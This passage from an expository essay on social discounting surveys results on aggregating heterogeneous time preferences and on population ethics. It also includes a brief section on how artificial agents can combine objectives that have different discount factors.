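This changes the verdict in the example. If A's and B's utilities in a single period have the same range, A's lifetime utility has a range five times as wide as B's, because constant utility of 1 for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to A and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 to B. Rescaling therefore gives B five times A's initial weight, so the good at date 2 should go to B. B's weight still shrinks towards zero, but A's weight doesn't overtake it until date 3.

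Sprumont's other solution multiplies the rescaled utilities instead of adding them. It is also time consistent and respects unanimity, but past consumption matters. An extra unit of rescaled utility raises the product by a larger proportion when it goes to someone whose lifetime total is low, so a planner who uses this rule has to know what each person has already consumed.

### Weaker forms of the Pareto condition

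A planner who wants a stationary ranking with a single discount factor can instead weaken the Pareto condition. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, required her to follow a preference only when everyone in every generation shares it. She can then use one constant discount factor without ignoring anyone. If the time horizon is long enough, she generally must be more patient in the long run than the most patient individual.

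To see why, suppose each generation contains one person like A and one like B, who care about their own period and later ones. The planner wants a discount factor of 0.95. She gives the first generation's A a weight of 1 and the second generation's A a weight of 0.05. The As' utility at date 1 then has a total weight of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. For the Bs, the second generation needs a weight of 0.45, since 0.5 + 0.45 is also 0.95. For people with discount factor β, the s-th generation after the first needs a weight of 0.95ˢ⁻¹(0.95 − β), which is positive only if the planner's discount factor is higher than β.

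However, she can overrule everyone alive today. A change that raises utility by 92 now and lowers it by 100 in the next period benefits both A and B at date 0, but she rejects it because she discounts the loss only to 95, which is more than the gain. The next generation would object to the change, so support for it is not unanimous in Feng and Ke's sense. That is a good reason to reject it if the next generation consists of new people, but a poor one if the same A and B live through both periods, because their later selves object only by disregarding their earlier gain.

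Hayashi and Lombardi also kept stationarity and weakened the Pareto condition. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, argued that some unanimous preferences do not deserve respect. In their example, Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. Ana would enjoy the baby but worries about the grown child, while Bob would find the baby tiresome but enjoy the grown child. Ana is patient and Bob is not. With equal weights, their utilities relative to having no child are as follows.

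| | With a baby | With a grown child | Discount factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.96 | −2 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Bob | −1.9 | 18 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Both would rather not have a child. But their average utility from having one is positive in both periods (0.03, then 8), so a household that averages their utilities should have the child whatever its discount factor. Billot and Qu call the agreement spurious. They would require society to follow a unanimous preference only if people would still hold it after exchanging discount factors. Ana and Bob would not, because Ana's total would be positive (1.76) with Bob's discount factor, and Bob's would be positive (15.92) with hers.

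The example resembles the bet between two animals who disagree about the weather, but the case for overriding people is weaker here. When two people hold opposite beliefs about rain, at least one is badly wrong, whereas Ana and Bob may not be wrong about anything. Both would also be worse off with the child by their own standards.

Even under this weaker condition, a compromise discount factor does not work for every comparison. A and B would still both favor the change of +48, −140 and +100 after exchanging discount factors, but the planner with a factor of 0.7 would reject it. Billot and Qu (2025), in *Stationary altruism and time consistency*, show that society can be time consistent without a dictator only if the condition is limited to comparisons involving two periods. The social discount factor is then a weighted average of the individual ones.

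With longer comparisons, society becomes less impatient as the delay grows. For A and B, the average discount factor is 0.7 over one period and (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 over two, whereas a constant discount rate would give 0.7² = 0.49 over two. Billot and Qu found that, under mild conditions, the longer the comparisons the condition covers, the more strongly society's patience increases over time. Their remedy therefore excludes the comparisons that Jackson and Yariv used in their proof.

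Dong-Xuan and Qu's *Restricted Dominant Unanimity and Social Discounting* (2024; journal version 2025) compares several principles based on what they call dominant unanimity. All of them allow a society to discount without a dictator, but each permits a different range of social discount factors, which depends on how individuals discount over a single period. Qu and Dong-Xuan's related paper, *Unilateral Dominance and Social Discounting* (2024), proposes a principle that gives priority to distant generations and makes society more patient than any of its members. So weakening the Pareto condition does not settle how patient society should be. Billot and Qu's version places the social discount factor between the individual ones, while Feng and Ke's places it above them all, and choosing between the two requires an ethical argument.

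### Artificial agents with several objectives

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design an agent to serve several people or goals. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) cites Zuber's theorem among the closest results in economics. Its example is an agent that can work or play in each period. Play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two values.

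| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up following the worst of the four plans. Pitis proved that no method of combining objectives with arbitrary discount factors can avoid such failures if it maximises expected utility, respects unanimous indifference, gives every objective some influence and rewards the agent without regard to its history.

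Pitis's remedy is to store one weight per objective and multiply it by that objective's discount factor after each step. After one period of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. These are Millner and Heal's weights before rescaling, and they have the same problem, which is that the first period's preferences govern all later periods. Pitis therefore suggests letting the stored weights drift back towards their current starting values, which sacrifices a little consistency so that preferences in later periods also count.

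In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked how much such an agent has to remember. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a one-time cost of $1 million each and earn $6 million each in every later year. Expanding at once is best for Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, and never expanding is best for Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3. The sum of their discounted earnings is highest if they wait two years before expanding. It is then about $14.1 million, compared with $13 million if they expand at once and $13.5 million if they never expand.

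An agent that sees only the current state of the hotel cannot carry out this plan, because the hotel looks the same in each year before the expansion, so the agent must also count the years. Bahmani and colleagues proved that there is always a best strategy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. If the discount factors are not too close together, an algorithm can find such a strategy efficiently. Finding the best strategy that doesn't count steps is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. When each discount factor is constant, Pitis's stored weights also depend only on the number of steps, so the agent needs to keep track of that number but not of who received what.

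## From past consumption to past generations

Everyone in Zuber's model lives through every date, so a planner who ignores the past ignores the earlier lives of people who are still alive. A planner can ignore people who have died and still take into account the earlier lives of the living.

Suppose she adds up the square roots of people's lifetime utilities, which gives more weight to gains for people whose lives have gone worse. Option P adds 7 to person 1's lifetime utility, and option Q adds 4 to person 2's.

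| Past utilities | Option P | Option Q |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | √16 + √0 = 4 | √9 + √4 = 5 |
| (0, 9) | √7 + √9 ≈ 5.6 | √0 + √13 ≈ 3.6 |

She picks Q after the first past and P after the second, so she has to know how well off both people have been. But a third person who died with a lifetime utility of 25 would add √25 = 5 to every entry in the table and change neither choice. The rule satisfies the Pareto condition and time consistency and can ignore the dead, violating only history independence.

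### Whether the past of the living should count

Hayashi argues that social evaluation should take the past into account. He compares the planner to a judge hearing a claim for compensation. The judge makes her own decision rather than carrying out an earlier one, but she has to trace what happened to work out what the claimant is owed.

Time consistency alone is too weak a constraint on a planner who takes history into account, so Hayashi adds a requirement he calls recurrence. The principles behind the first ranking must still hold after every update, although the weights on individuals may change. The square-root rule fails this test. At the first date, multiplying everyone's utility by the same number never changes its ranking, but this is no longer true after the past (9, 0). The rule then picks Q, but if both gains were 25 times as large it would pick P, by about 13.6 to 13.

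A different property does survive updating, which is that adding the same amount to everyone's lifetime utility leaves the ranking unchanged. Hayashi combines it with the Pareto condition, aversion to inequality and some standard conditions. If everyone has the same discount factor β, the planner must then use either a weighted sum or

W = −Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−λUᵢ),

where Uᵢ is lifetime utility and a higher λ means more aversion to inequality. At date t, lifetime utility consists of a past part, Hᵢ, and a future part, βᵗFᵢ. The exponential splits into a product:

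exp(−λ(Hᵢ + βᵗFᵢ)) = exp(−λHᵢ) × exp(−λβᵗFᵢ).

The past therefore affects only the weights. Person i's weight becomes proportional to aᵢ exp(−λHᵢ), so it is lower for someone who has done well so far. The parameter λ shrinks to λβᵗ.

Suppose Ant and Grasshopper start with equal weights, λ is 1, utility is total food and there is no discounting. After a summer in which Ant ate one unit and Grasshopper two, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. Giving Ant the last unit then has a value of −0.54, and splitting it has a value of −0.61, so Ant keeps it. If there were three units to share in winter, the planner would give Ant two and Grasshopper one, which brings both totals to three. Ant also keeps the last unit in the ancient ending, but here the reason is that Ant has eaten less, rather than what someone decided in summer. This result also depends on measuring utility by food alone. If an animal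 with no winter food dies and its utility falls far below zero, the same rule gives Grasshopper a share.

Hayashi's rule can also give the extravagant twin a different weight from the burgled one, which is impossible when weights depend only on the date. Ada's decade of extravagance raises her past utility and lowers her weight, while a burglary does neither.

Within Hayashi's class of rules, a planner with a common discount factor can ignore past utilities only by using a weighted sum with constant weights. She then has to give up any aversion to inequality between lifetimes, and many people will think that ignoring the past is not worth that loss.

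### Generations that do not overlap

If each generation lives for a single period, its row in the table has only one cell. The group of cells from any date onwards either contains that cell or leaves it out, so no two separable groups overlap in the way Gorman's theorem requires, and the proof of additivity fails.

Additivity fails too, as Mononen (2024), in *Dynamically Consistent Intergenerational Welfare*, shows. Mononen studies planners who measure every generation's utility on a common scale, respect the Pareto condition across generations and have stationary, suitably continuous rankings. Such a planner must use the rule

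V(x₀, x₁, …) = min (1 − δ)x₀ + δV(x₁, x₂, …),

where δ ranges between two fixed discount factors, or the same rule with a maximum in place of the minimum. If the two factors are 0.4 and 0.6, the planner compares the present generation's utility with the value of everything after it, and multiplies the lower of the two by 0.6 and the higher by 0.4.

This rule meets Zuber's conditions. V rises with the present generation's utility and with the value of the future, so the rule satisfies the Pareto condition. The value of the future doesn't depend on earlier generations, so the ranking is history independent. Every generation applies the same formula to itself and the generations after it, which makes the ranking time consistent and stationary.

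To see that the rule is not additive, suppose option P gives the first two generations 11 and 10, and option Q gives them 10 and 12. All later generations get the same amount under both options.

| Each later generation gets | Option P | Option Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.80 | 6.88 |
| 20 | 12.20 | 12.08 |

A sum with one term per generation can't represent this ranking, because the later generations' terms would cancel and could not reverse the choice. This planner can ignore past generations, but she can't compare two generations without knowing how well off their descendants will be.

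The argument for additivity applies again when lives overlap, but only in part if the overlap is short. Suppose each generation lives for two periods, and its second period is the next generation's first. Its row now shares one cell with the group of cells from its second date onwards, and neither contains the other. Each generation that has a successor must therefore have an additive utility, but welfare need not be a weighted sum of these utilities. With two such generations, U₁ + √U₂ meets the conditions of Zuber's first result, because the first generation is no longer alive when the second has past consumption.

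If lives last three periods, neighbouring generations share a date at which both have a past and a future. Both rows then overlap the group of cells from that date onwards, just as Ant's and Grasshopper's rows overlapped the winter column. If such generations form an unbroken chain, the weighted sum follows for all of them. Real populations form such chains, so full history independence has the same consequences for them as in Zuber's model. A planner who wants to avoid those consequences can adopt a weaker condition and ignore only the dead.

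### Independence of the utilities of the dead

In *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) defend this more modest position. They think that history must matter to some extent, because a living person's lifetime utility includes the years already lived. But they think that decisions should not depend on how well off long-dead people were.

Their condition, independence of the utilities of the dead, applies to people whose lives are over and who had the same lifetime utility, birth date and length of life in both options. The ranking of the options must not depend on how high those people's utilities were. In the formal version, everyone else is born after these people have died, so the condition alone does not restrict the ranking if all generations overlap.

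It becomes much stronger in combination with a Pareto condition that makes two options equally good whenever everyone has the same lifetime utility in both. Under that condition, birth dates don't matter. Suppose a decision affects some people and leaves others unaffected. The planner can imagine that the affected people are all born later, after the unaffected have died, without changing her ranking. The unaffected are now dead people whose utilities must not matter. Moving the births back leaves the ranking as it was, so the utilities of the unaffected did not matter in the original case either. Every group of people is therefore separable, and if the ranking is also continuous and impartial, the planner must maximise

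Σᵢ g(Uᵢ)

for some continuous and increasing function g. The square-root rule is one example. Ignoring the dead thus leaves the planner free to give priority to people with worse lives, which ignoring the past of the living does not.

One might object that nobody could have been born centuries later than they were. Blackorby and colleagues reply that pregnancies vary in length, so a birth date can shift by some months, and that this is enough for their results. They also offer a version with fixed birth dates, in which two populations of the same size are equally good if they contain the same list of utilities.

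A rule that discounts lives by birth date can also ignore the dead, because their terms are constants. But the Pareto condition excludes such a rule. If an earlier birth counts for more, the rule treats moving a birth to an earlier date while slightly lowering that person's utility as an improvement, although one person loses and nobody gains. Zuber's stationary formula has this problem if a planner extends it to people born at different dates, because it multiplies a life by β for each period of delay. In *Birth-date dependent population ethics* (1997), Blackorby and colleagues weakened the Pareto condition so that birth dates could matter, and obtained principles with a recursive structure.

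Blackorby and colleagues show that discounting can make the present generation worse off, although some people favour it because it protects that generation from large sacrifices. Suppose three people, born one after another, have well-being levels of 28, 4 and 44 under one option and 24 each under another. The first option has the higher total, 76 against 72. If each person's well-being counts half as much as that of the person born before, the second option has the higher total, 42 against 41, and the first person gets 24 instead of 28. Blackorby and colleagues would rather guarantee the present generation a minimum level of well-being.

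### Populations of different sizes

Many decisions affect who will exist. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit used ancient Egypt to criticise average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average lifetime utility. If the average includes everyone who has ever lived, then whether a couple should have a child depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, so research in Egyptology is relevant to the decision.

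Suppose ten people have lived and died, and the planner can add one person with a lifetime utility of 5. If the ten had 2 each, adding the person raises the average from 2 to about 2.27. If they had 8 each, it lowers the average from 8 to about 7.73. The new person's life is the same in both cases and nothing can affect the ten, but judging by the average favors adding the person only in the first case. This violates independence of the utilities of the dead.

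That condition leads instead to critical-level principles, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, proved. A critical level is a lifetime utility, c, such that adding a person at that level makes a population neither better nor worse. The principles rank populations by

Σᵢ [g(Uᵢ) − g(c)].

Their 2005 book, whose section on temporal consistency Zuber cites, derives the same formula from a condition called existence independence, under which adding the same people to both options never changes their ranking. The critical level is then the same for every population. Suppose population u is as good as u with an extra person at c. Adding another population, v, to both sides and then removing u from both doesn't change the ranking, so v is as good as v with an extra person at c. To compare populations of different sizes, the planner can therefore add people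 at c to the smaller one until the numbers match and compare the sums of g(Uᵢ). Summing g(Uᵢ) − g(c) over the people in each original population gives the same ranking.

Under these principles the Egyptians don't affect the evaluation, but c is difficult to choose. If c is the level at which a life is just worth living, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If c is higher, a large enough population of lives worth living but below c is worse than a population of terrible lives. With c = 5 and no transformation by g, ten people at −100 have a value of −1,050, while 300 people at 1 have a value of −1,200.

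Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, raises another objection to subtracting a constant for each life. The subtraction makes the value of a population depend on where one life ends and another begins. With c = 5, a single life with utility 12 contributes 7, but if it counts as two lives with utility 6 each, they contribute only 2. Thornley concludes that we should accept the total view, under which c is zero and the division makes no difference.

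### The case for letting the dead count

Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, defend a rule under which unaffected people can matter. Rank-discounted utilitarianism orders generations from worst off to best off and discounts them by their position in that order:

W = u(x₍₁₎) + βu(x₍₂₎) + β²u(x₍₃₎) + …

The rule treats generations impartially because only their rank affects their weight. If later generations are richer, the rule discounts them as an ordinary discount factor would, which spares poorer generations heavy sacrifices. If climate change makes later generations poorer, they get more weight than the present generation.

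Suppose β is 0.6, u(x) = x, and a planner can give two future people either 1 and 4 or 2 each. One other person has already died.

| The dead person's level | Future people get 1 and 4 | Future people get 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.20 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 3.92 |

When the dead person's level is 2, they rank between the two future people in the first option and lower the weight of the one who gets 4. But a dead person who was worse off than all the affected people lowers all their weights in the same proportion, and one who was better off than all of them leaves their weights unchanged. If the number of people is the same in both options, only dead people whose levels fall between those of the affected people can reverse the choice.

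Zuber and Asheim defend this dependence with a similar pair of comparisons. One might prefer the stream (1, 4, 5, 5, …) to (2, 2, 5, 5, …) but still prefer (2, 2, 2, 2, …) to (1, 4, 2, 2, …). The generation that receives 4 is the second worst off in the first case but the best off in the second. They see no obvious reason to resolve both conflicts in the same way, so they require separability only when changes preserve the order of generations from worst to best off.

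The rule also has advantages in population ethics. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, combine it with a critical level. With β = 0.6, the weights never add up to more than 2.5, however many people there are. The 300 people at 1 then have a value of about −10, and the ten people at −100 have a value of about −261. The same limit on the weights blocks the repugnant conclusion. But Asheim and Zuber acknowledge a drawback, which is that a slight gain for the worst-off person can outweigh large losses for many better-off people.

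They favour counting only people who are alive now or will exist in the future, which excludes the Egyptians. But this conflicts with time consistency. Suppose the person at 2 is still alive and will die with that lifetime utility whatever the planner does. The planner counts this person today and plans to give the future people 2 each. After the death, she compares 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 with 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 and switches to the unequal option. She can avoid the reversal by continuing to count the dead, but then she needs to know how well off they were. Average utilitarians face the same choice. The problem doesn't arise under a critical-level principle, because removing a person subtracts the same amount from the value of both options.

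### Unaffected people and risk

Gustafsson and colleagues derive critical-level principles without imposing any condition about the dead. They start from a choice between two prospects with two equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect F | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann does not exist, Bob 7 |
| Prospect G | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Ann does not exist, Bob 1 |

The choice doesn't affect Ann. Bob gets 1 or 7 under F and 1 or 9 under G, so his chances are better under G. Gustafsson and colleagues require the planner to choose G. An average utilitarian chooses F, because its expected average is 4 and G's is 3. Rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.6 also favours F, by 4.3 to 3.7. An egalitarian could defend F by pointing out that it keeps Ann and Bob equal whenever both exist, but would have to accept worse chances for Bob with no benefit to Ann.

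The general principle covers only people who are certain to exist, so applying it never requires comparing existence with non-existence. Gustafsson and colleagues combine it with the requirement that a prospect better in every state is better overall. They then derive existence independence using the three-prospect argument from their fixed-population result, except that the unaffected people now exist in only one state. With impartiality, continuity and a minimal assumption about critical levels, the planner must maximise the expected value of Σᵢ [φ(Uᵢ) − φ(c)]. She can therefore ignore everyone her choice doesn't affect, including the dead.

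These principles imply only the family that includes total utilitarianism, although the paper's title says they imply total utilitarianism itself. Total utilitarianism is the case in which φ makes no adjustment and c is the level at which a life is just worth living. The conditions also allow other values of c and other choices of φ, including those that favour the worse off.

Gustafsson and colleagues also apply their mathematics to dates instead of states. Under their first condition, one history is better than another if each of its periods would be better than the corresponding period in the other, supposing each lasted for ever. Under the second, only the number of good and bad periods matters for people who live through the whole span, not their order. These conditions again lead to a sum over people and periods, although neither requires the planner to ignore the past. Someone who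 thinks a life that improves is better than one that declines will reject the second condition. Gustafsson and colleagues reply that such a person has already rejected the way macroeconomists add up welfare over time.
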